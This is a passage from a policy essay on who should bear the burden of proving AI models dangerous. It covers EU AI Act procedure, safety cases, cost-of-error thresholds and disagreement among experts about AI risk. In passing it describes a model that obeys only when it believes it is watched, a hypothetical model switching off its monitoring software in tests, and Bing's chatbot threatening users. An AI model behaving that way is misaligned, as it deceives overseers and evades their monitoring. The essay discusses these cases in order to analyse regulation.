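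The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of producing evidence on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a developer with an inconclusive case will lose. The developer should include benchmark results, or forecasts if it is still training the model. It may see the Commission's file and comment on a draft rejection, but its duties continue in the meantime. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that "sufficiently substantiated" sets a lower standard than "manifestly".

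The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a model safe, so in practice the developer has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A mediocre model might therefore escape the classification with no safeguards, which a powerful model could not do even with excellent ones. This test is sensible if the classification only decides who must do safety work, but it would be a poor way to decide which models to ban.

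The most advanced models used for comparison also change every few months, while the threshold has stayed the same. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although Article 51(3) requires it to make one when necessary. As the number of ordinary models above 10^25 operations grows, more developers will have a good argument under a procedure that the Act reserves for exceptions.

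The Commission carries the burden when a model is below the threshold. Article 52(4) lets it designate such a model as a systemic risk using criteria in an annex, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) describes an internal document showing that the Commission had given low priority to further rules on those criteria.

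There seems to be no public record of a developer using Article 52(2) to contest a systemic-risk classification. The Commission's AI Office received its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies. It could therefore settle a classification dispute without outsiders hearing of it. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and the first sign of a successful rebuttal might be that an expected model is missing from the list.

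### Affirmative safety and safety cases

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes a much heavier burden. Before developing or deploying a high-risk AI system, a company would have to show a regulator that it keeps each kind of risk below a limit set by the regulator. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. It doesn't specify whether these limits apply to each model or each year. If they apply to each model, 50 models that each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have a combined risk of about 1 in 2,000.

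The proposal borrows from nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. An AI company could offer evidence about its model's behavior, inner workings and training, and about security and emergency plans. In one suggested test, the company's tools must distinguish between two models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, one of which follows instructions only when it infers that someone is monitoring it. Wasil and colleagues conceded that research on models' inner workings could not yet add much to an argument for safety.

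A company might present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. After a fire on a British Nimrod military aircraft killed its crew of 14 in 2006, an official review found that the contractor's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. It also found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

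Neither the EU nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois make affirmative safety a condition of release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, comes closer because companies that sign it write a report before releasing a model, explaining why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. But the companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted the regulator to set the limits. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose that these were choices.

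Safety cases have made more progress as a research subject. Clymer and others suggested in 2024 that a developer could argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy. The UK's AI Security Institute has since worked on safety case templates. The first argument is the easiest to make, but it gets weaker with each generation of models.

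### The burden Anthropic placed on itself

Anthropic reached that point in May 2025. Its safety policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company could rule out this ability in its earlier models but not in Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having determined that the model had it. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as people who had only the internet.

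Anthropic had in effect presumed that the model was dangerous and failed to rebut the presumption, but the consequences were mild. The company added software to block dangerous answers, tightened security around the weights, and released the model the same day. It also judged its own evidence, so nobody can tell from this episode how a company would behave if an inconclusive test prevented a launch.

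In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's unilateral commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It reasoned that a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic now publishes safety plans and regular risk reports, one of which the evaluation group METR has reviewed. The company still argues in public that the risk is low, but it no longer promises to stop if that argument fails. A statute could restore the requirement to stop and apply it to competitors as well, which would address Anthropic's reason for dropping the commitment.

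### Arguments over a developer burden

Developers have the model, the training data, the usage logs and the staff who understand them, so they can usually answer a safety question faster and more cheaply than anyone else. But they can also choose which answers to share, and drug trials show how much this can distort the public evidence. Turner and others (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with what journals had published. Of the 36 trials whose results the FDA considered negative or questionable, 3 were published as such, 11 were published as if they were positive, and 22 were not published. The FDA knew about all 74 because companies had to submit them. An AI statute should likewise require developers to submit every relevant test they run, including those with unfavorable results.

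Putting the burden on developers also gives them a reason to look for danger. If the state has to prove harm, a company that never tests its model leaves the state without evidence, and the near-empty notices filed under the old American chemicals law suggest that companies recognize this. Developers who pay for an evaluation might hire a lenient evaluator, so the regulator could assign the evaluator and bill the developer.

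Nobody can prove that a model is absolutely safe, which is the most common objection to putting the burden on developers. But a statute can require less, such as evidence that the rate of incidents is below a set limit. A developer that sees no incidents in about 150 trials can be 95% confident that the rate under test conditions is below 2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 trials without an incident, and they would have to resemble ordinary use. A limit of this kind therefore works for behavior that evaluators can provoke and count. For rare catastrophes, a developer would need to explain why its model would not cause one, and current science often can't support such an explanation. The objection is still strong for these risks, and a legislature that ignores it may ban models without meaning to.

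Delay is the objection with the best data. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared new drugs in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs each year by more than half. The law probably explains only part of that drop, since drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the decline there was smaller. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because patients whom a not-yet-approved drug might have saved are much harder to identify than patients whom a bad drug has killed.

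But the FDA later became much faster, even though manufacturers still carried the burden. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge fees and hire more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. It also found that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.1% to 3.5%. For drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's median first review took 303 days, compared with 366 at its European counterpart. Even 303 days would be far too slow for AI, where a model can be out of date within a year. A regulator with too few staff could delay every release without finding a danger, so an AI law needs a deadline, as in the ninety-day rule.

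Putting the burden on developers may also favor large companies. If an evaluation and its paperwork cost $5 million, that is 0.5% of a $1 billion development budget but 25% of a $20 million one. A capability or computation threshold can exempt most small developers, and the government can publish standard tests so that companies need not invent their own. These measures help less when a small company builds a highly capable model cheaply, because the threshold would still cover it. Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation duties have not stifled innovation in aviation, and have even helped by making liability more predictable. That may be right, but two manufacturers dominate the market for large airliners, so aviation offers little reassurance about competition, even though development costs probably explain most of that dominance.

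### When the party with the burden lacks access

Whoever carries the burden needs access to evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. In many of them, people challenging a system had to justify their request for evidence, which they often couldn't do without the evidence itself. The company can also object that the material is a trade secret, contains users' private data, or would cost too much to produce. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". Many of the claims failed or settled before trial.

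TrueAllele is a program that analyzes DNA for criminal trials. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties fought over access. In 2015 a California appeals court thought that published descriptions and validation studies were enough. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies. The New Jersey defendant could also point to a similar program, whose code had become available because of an order in an earlier case. An audit had found that this second program left out some of the less informative genetic data, an omission that its documentation had not revealed and that could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty.

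Formal access may not be enough either. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. The lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on the work when the programs and search results on one machine were deleted, and each side blamed the other.

Cen and colleagues selected these cases to study disputes over access, so the cases don't show how often such disputes arise. Most involved criminal defendants or private plaintiffs, who can't open an investigation. A regulator can have much stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate models, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code. An American state that took on the burden without such powers would be in roughly the EPA's position before 2016. Moving the burden to the developer doesn't solve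 this, because an official who can't test the model has to trust the developer's proof, much as the California judges did.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for disputes over access. If a developer refuses the state's request for a model's weights, for example, the judge first asks whether the state could prove its case with what it already has, and whether it could do so with everything the developer has. The state gets no further access if what it has is already enough, or if everything the developer has would still not be enough.

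Next, the judge divides the dollar value of the requested access to the state by its expected cost to the developer, and compares this ratio with the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged problem. Suppose the state requests the model's weights, but supervised queries would be enough to reproduce the problem. The queries are worth $10 million to the state and have an expected cost to the developer of $1 million, a ratio of 10. The weights are worth $15 million but have an expected cost of $30 million, a ratio of 0.5, so the judge refuses the request. The state could still ask for the queries.

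Finally, the developer may offer a safer substitute that would prove the same thing, or let the judge assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable. The substitute option is the most useful part, since good documentation and enough computing power can sometimes replace access to the model itself. The ratios look more precise than they are, because a judge would have to get the figures from two parties that both have reason to exaggerate.

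### Splitting the burden

A statute can divide the burden between developers and regulators. In 2000 the FDA moved to withdraw approval of Baytril, an antibiotic for poultry, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The agency first had to produce evidence raising serious questions about the drug's safety. Bayer, the manufacturer, then had to prove that the drug was safe. Bayer lost, but Baytril stayed on the market until 2005. A statute should therefore also specify what happens to the product during the dispute. Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties apply while the Commission considers its objections.

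The opposite split requires the developer to produce the evidence and the regulator to make the case. The EU enforces the AI Act this way. The Commission can require developers to hand over documents and open their models to testing, but it has to establish a breach before it imposes a fine. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the developer may see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. This split suits AI fairly well because it uses the developer's knowledge without asking for a proof of safety that nobody can give, but it depends on the regulator having enough expertise to understand the evidence.

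The original ninety-day rule makes the developer produce a test, but nobody has to be persuaded of anything, so a model with alarming results could go on sale the next day. The stricter version could fix this by letting the state extend the wait only if it proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the model exceeds the 2% limit. The developer would have to hand over all its relevant test results and allow supervised testing. If it refused, the official could assume that the missing results were unfavorable.

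With four incidents in 200 trials, the state would lose under this version. The statute could therefore let the official order more trials, at the developer's expense, before the 90 days run out. If another 800 trials brought the total to 32 incidents in 1,000, the plausible range would narrow to between 2.2% and 4.5%, and the state would win. If the total were 8 in 1,000, the range would be about 0.3% to 1.6%, and the developer could release the model.

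## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

Once a legislature has decided who must prove that a model is dangerous, it has to decide how probable the danger must be before a restriction applies. It could pick a round number, or calculate the threshold from how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a model is either harmless or dangerous, where dangerous means that releasing it would cause a catastrophe. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous, R the cost of restricting a harmless model (wrongful restriction), and P the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one (wrongful permission). P equals the harm that the restriction would have prevented minus the cost of the restriction.

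If the state restricts the model, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × R. If the state permits the release, the expected cost of a mistake is *p* × P. Restricting is the better choice when

*p* × P > (1 − *p*) × R,

which simplifies to

*p* > R ÷ (R + P).

The following figures for the ninety-day rule are invented. The delay costs society $2 billion, far more than the developer's $40 million in lost sales, because customers also lose the use of the model. A dangerous release causes $200 billion of harm. The rule prevents half of that harm on average, because evaluators find some faults in time for the developer to fix them but miss others.

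| | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The state applies the rule | $2 billion | $102 billion |
| The state permits the release | $0 | $200 billion |

R is therefore 2 and P is 200 − 102 = 98, so the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 98), or 2%. The rule produces an expected gain of $1 billion for a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous, and an expected loss of $1 billion for a model with a 1% chance.

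This 2% is the probability of a catastrophe. The 2% limit in the stricter ninety-day rule applied to the share of test trials in which a model switched off its monitoring software. A model could exceed that limit and still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Where the formula comes from

John Kaplan, a law professor, introduced the formula into legal scholarship in 1968 to explain when a jury should convict. He compared the harm of convicting an innocent person with the harm of acquitting a guilty one (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*). *The Uncertainty of Proof* (Ligertwood, 1976) gives the example of someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. That person should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

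Kaplan's idea soon reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a pocketbook, while acknowledging that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Brennan's majority opinion held that the Constitution requires that standard for children accused of crimes. Justice John Harlan agreed in a separate opinion. Citing Kaplan, he wrote that the choice of a standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two mistakes.

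Doctors use the same reasoning when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

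The formula suits the ninety-day rule better than it suits a criminal trial. Ligertwood imagines a man with a bad reputation and no job, whom the police accuse of one burglary in a long series. A jury might think that acquitting the real burglar would do great harm and that convicting this man would do little, even if he were innocent. Under the formula, the jury could then convict him on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed. The ninety-day rule does not punish anyone for a past act, so this objection has little force there.

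In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) also separates penalties for past acts from decisions about future conduct, such as licenses and drug approvals. He compares the second kind to medical decisions, which depend on the size of the harms and benefits as well as their probability. For instance, an examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before licensing him to carry hazardous substances than before giving him an ordinary license. Kaplow concludes that the probability needed to prohibit an act should be very low if the act could do great harm. The *Ethyl* court reasoned similarly when it treated danger as a combination of probability and severity.

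### Which figure matters most

P already subtracts the cost of the delay, so R + P equals the harm that the rule prevents. The threshold is therefore

cost of delay ÷ (harm × share prevented) = 2 ÷ (200 × 0.5) = 2%.

The table changes one figure at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Figure | Threshold at a low value | Threshold at a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | 1% (at $1 billion) | 4% (at $4 billion) |
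| Harm from a dangerous release | 20% (at $20 billion) | 0.2% (at $2 trillion) |
| Share of the harm prevented | 10% (at a 10% share) | 1.1% (at a 90% share) |

Doubling the cost of the delay doubles the threshold, and doubling either of the other figures halves it, so the formula is equally sensitive to all three. In practice, the harm from a catastrophe probably matters most, because estimates of it vary the most. An economist could estimate the cost of a delay from sales and customer surveys, perhaps to within a factor of two, but reasonable people could disagree about the harm from a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.

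The share of harm a rule prevents gets less attention than it should. If that share is below 1%, the delay does more harm than the rule prevents, even when the model is certain to be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) similarly argues that slowing AI development is valuable only if safety research turns the extra time into protection. Nobody has measured how productive that research is.

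In Gan's illustrative scenario, a developer must bring the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1%. This takes at least 17 months, even if all its computing power goes to safety research. If that research were half as productive as assumed, the developer would need more than 34 months, but a rival might take the lead after 30. A state defending the ninety-day rule should likewise collect evidence on how many dangerous faults evaluators find and how many of these faults developers can fix in 90 days.

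### What legal standards imply about costs

The formula also works in reverse. If a law requires a probability *t* before the state may restrict a model, it implies that the ratio of R to P is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

| Required probability of harm | Implied cost of a wrongful restriction |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 of the cost of a wrongful permission |
| 10% | 1/9 of the cost |
| 50% | The same cost |
| 75% | 3 times the cost |
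| 90% | 9 times the cost |

A preponderance of the evidence corresponds to a probability of 50%. Kaplow notes that some people loosely associate clear and convincing evidence with 75%. A 10% chance of persecution can be enough for asylum, which implies that refusing someone who would be persecuted is nine times as bad as accepting someone who would not be.

Suppose the legislature allowed the state to apply the ninety-day rule only if a catastrophe was more likely than not. It would be treating a needless 90-day delay as no less serious than a failure to restrict a dangerous model. With the other figures unchanged, that would make sense only if the delay cost $50 billion, which is 25 times the assumed amount. The state would also have to permit a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, although applying the rule would save an expected

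0.40 × $100 billion − $2 billion = $38 billion.

Harlan defended the preponderance standard for lawsuits over money because a mistake in favor of one side is generally no worse than a mistake in favor of the other. That reasoning fails when one of the mistakes is a catastrophe, though the state can still use a preponderance standard to prove that the risk exceeds 2%.

A fixed standard can be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of concluding that a useless drug works. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated what this limit should be by weighing the cost of approving a useless drug against the cost of rejecting an effective one. For terminal illnesses with no existing therapy, such as pancreatic cancer, they arrived at 27.9%. For less deadly conditions, such as prostate cancer, they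 found that 2.5% was too lenient.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The calculation so far treats the state's choice as final, but the state can lift a restriction later, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* credits Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) with showing how this asymmetry can favor waiting. A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, once it knows more about what the forest is worth. If it clears the forest now, it can't use that information. Economists call the value of being able to use that information the quasi-option value.

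Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1.5% chance that a model is dangerous. That is below the threshold, so a 90-day delay is not justified. The regulator could instead hold the model for 30 days and run a test that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. If the test raises an alarm, the regulator extends the delay to the full 90 days, which prevents half the harm, as before. Otherwise the developer may release the model after 30 days.

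Of 1,000 such models, 15 would be dangerous. The test would raise an alarm for 12 of these and for about 49 of the 985 harmless ones. If the cost of delay accrues evenly, the totals for all 1,000 models are as follows.

| Policy | Cost of delay | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90 days for every model | $2,000 billion | $1,500 billion | −$500 billion |
| 30 days, and 60 more after an alarm | $748 billion | $1,200 billion | $452 billion |

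The short delay gains about $450 million per model, even though the probability that a model is dangerous starts below 2%. That probability rises to about 20% (12 out of 61) if the test raises an alarm and falls to about 0.3% (3 out of 939) if it doesn't. The delay is worthwhile only because the test helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones and the regulator acts on the result.

The regulator could also permit the release and withdraw the model if a later test indicated a danger. That might work for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, provided the test finished before the harm occurred, but published weights cannot be withdrawn.

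Waiting is less useful if most of the information comes from using the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not development went ahead. Developers learn about some faults only after many people use a model, so a delay also postpones that knowledge.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning about a technology both by waiting and by scaling it up. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, while scaling up may commit society to a dangerous technology. They propose a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy has the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The proof assumes that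 nobody can scale the technology back down, which is truer of published weights than of a chatbot.

Restrictions can also do irreversible damage. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where delay risks permanent warming and action commits money that nobody can recover. A small AI developer might run out of money during a 90-day wait, and lifting the restriction later would not bring the company back. The legislature should include such losses in R.

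### Very large harms and the risks of restricting

If a dangerous release would cause $200 trillion of harm instead of $200 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 50,000. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite harm, the threshold falls to zero, and even a far-fetched story about extinction could justify the ninety-day rule.

The best reply is that restrictions can cause catastrophes too. A delay might help a less careful rival take the lead, or leave hospitals waiting for a model that could find flaws in their software before attackers do. Suppose the rule itself adds a 0.5% chance of an equally costly catastrophe. With the original figures, R rises to

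2 + 0.005 × 200 = 3,

and the threshold rises from 2% to 3%. If the harm is $200 trillion, R is about $1 trillion, because the added risk is now much more serious than the delay. The rule would prevent $100 trillion of harm from a dangerous model, so the threshold is about 1%. It stays near 1% however large the harm becomes, because the harm appears on both sides of the comparison. The rule has to remove more risk than it adds.

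Opponents of a restriction therefore need evidence for the risks they describe, just as the state does. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival in AI, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A three-month halt in development could use up much of that lead. But the ninety-day rule delays only release, so a developer can train its next model while it waits.

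Existing models also stay in use during a delay. Gan notes that a pause stops the danger of building a stronger model but not the danger of operating current ones. If a new model is safer than the one it would replace, the delay prolongs the older model's risks, which should also be counted in R.

A very low threshold is also hard to apply. An official applying a threshold of 1 in 50,000 might have to distinguish that risk from one of 1 in 500,000. Current tests of AI models cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophe that precisely, so the state would need a way to decide without a reliable probability.

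### How a threshold changes developers' behavior

The formula treats the set of models that developers bring to the regulator as fixed. Kaplow's main criticism of traditional standards of proof is that they don't account for how people behave beforehand. A lower standard deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones. The best standard for penalties depends on how many acts of each kind it prevents, which is almost unrelated to whether a particular defendant is probably guilty.

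Kaplow shows that requiring stronger evidence could increase the number of mistaken penalties. When people have less reason to fear being penalized by mistake, more of them take up harmless activities that can look harmful, and some of them are wrongly penalized.

He accepts that the simpler formula works better for licenses and approvals, but he describes many of these as mixed cases because companies consider the later decision when choosing investments. The ninety-day rule is a mixed case. A developer that expects a test may fix faults earlier, but it may also cancel a promising model or keep its capabilities just below the threshold.

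The formula can include these effects too, much as Kaplow adds them to the balance in mixed cases. Suppose developers cancel one harmless model for every 50 they bring to the regulator, and each canceled model would have been worth $25 billion. The rule then costs another $0.5 billion for each model they bring, and the threshold rises to 2.5%. If developers also fix more faults in advance, so that the rule prevents 60% of the harm instead of half, the threshold falls to about 2.1%. Both adjustments are guesses, and Kaplow concedes that the evidence needed to set standards this way is not readily available.

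### Judges who do not calculate

Courts seldom use this kind of arithmetic. In his classic critique *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe concluded that other scholars had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in law. He added that even if such methods made trials much more accurate, they would conflict too much with other important values for courts to use them generally.

Judge Richard Posner tried to introduce a similar formula for emergency orders. In Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, and the distributor obtained a preliminary injunction. Posner wrote that a judge should grant one only if

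probability that the plaintiff wins × harm to the plaintiff without the order > probability that the plaintiff loses × harm to the defendant from the order.

The judge adds any harm to the public to the appropriate side. Suppose a developer with a 40% chance of winning asks a judge to suspend the ninety-day rule for a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous. The left side is 0.40 × $2 billion, or $0.8 billion, and the right side is 0.60 × 3% of $100 billion, or $1.8 billion. The right side is larger, so the judge should refuse to suspend the rule.

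Posner said he was summarizing the traditional factors and did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket". He admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on these factors, and he upheld the distributor's injunction without precise figures for either side's harm. Even so, in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, a case in Posner's own court, the Seventh Circuit, Judge Will called the formula "intellectually diverting" and defended the traditional test.

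A legislature can avoid most of this difficulty by calculating the threshold itself and writing it into the statute. The factfinder would then decide, on a preponderance of the evidence, whether a model exceeds it. Ligertwood suggested a similar division for Australian civil cases. In *Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about alleged adultery, Justice Owen Dixon wrote that the gravity of the consequences affects whether a court should be satisfied with the proof. Ligertwood proposed that judges first use the consequences to set the standard, as a question of law, and then decide whether the evidence meets it.

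If legislators publish their figures, a developer can dispute specific ones, such as the $200 billion of harm or the assumption that the rule prevents half of it. That should be a better argument than one over whether a risk is "significant". But the figures can also help the challenger, as EPA's own estimates did in the asbestos case.

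## Deciding when no reliable probability can be given

A 2% threshold does not help an official who cannot tell whether a model's risk is 0.1% or 10%. U.S. wildlife officials had the same problem when they had to decide whether a horned lizard was a threatened species. Scientists had discredited the old method of counting the lizards, and a new one was not ready. Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, uses this case to show that an agency must sometimes decide even when nobody has a rational basis for an estimate.

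### Deep uncertainty and the spread of expert estimates

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can attach probabilities to outcomes, as with a throw of two dice, and uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty, and wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." The term "deep uncertainty" also covers cases where experts offer probabilities but cannot agree on them or on the model for calculating them.

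Current estimates of catastrophic AI risk fit this description. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and the chance by 2100 at 2% and 10%, respectively.

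Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, got much higher numbers from 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk. Much of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from definitions, because Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. They note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

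Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions about the near future whose answers might bring their estimates closer, but they expected the best one to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

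Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that its owners can switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the other expect advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own, including self-preservation. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the size of each cluster is a rough guess. But the clusters help explain why new data might not settle the argument. If a model switches off its monitoring software in 40 of 1,000 trials, one expert might see a software fault and another an early sign of a dangerous goal.

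Individual experts are often unsure of their own forecasts about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half.

None of these surveys estimates the risk of a particular model, which the cost-of-error formula requires. If an official asked a panel of experts about the developer's model and averaged their answers, whoever chose the panel would in effect decide the case. Suppose each skeptic says 0.12% and each concerned expert says 20%. A panel of nine skeptics and one concerned expert would average 2.1%, and the ninety-day rule would apply. With a tenth skeptic, the average would fall to 1.9%, and the developer could release the model.

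Some decision theorists would reply that people can always assign at least a rough probability, and that anyone who acts has implicitly done so. Vermeule does not dispute this and says his argument can be restated in their terms. But such a probability gives the official little help, because nothing in the evidence favors 1% over 3%, and a judge cannot check either figure.

### Whether to wait for stronger evidence

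When uncertainty is deep, governments could wait until it shrinks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recommends no policy, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

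California faced this dilemma in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster, but wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, was narrower and relied mainly on transparency, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

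In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers made the best-known academic case for stronger evidence. They argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also called for more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, restricting it has drawbacks without protecting anyone. One of the seventeen, Arvind Narayanan, also objected to acting on forecasts. In *AI Snake Oil*, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

 

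In 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others focused more on producing evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor models afterward and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recommended agreeing in advance on what to do if particular evidence appears.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for AI companies or received funding from them. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before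 it exploded.

Casper and colleagues draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

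The history of tobacco shows that an industry can exploit a demand for proof, but it isn't evidence that the AI risk is real. The U.S. Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe.

The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it, for example by requiring documentation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, and they propose 15 goals for such rules.

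| Area | Goals |
|---|---|
| Government knowledge | An AI governance institute; registration of frontier models |
| Company documentation | Basic facts about each model; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | Access to these documents for officials and, with redactions, the public; comparison of companies' documents in court; whistleblower protection; incident reports |
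| Tracing | Labels on AI-generated content |

By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States only the first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls on governments to set up reporting systems that generate evidence.

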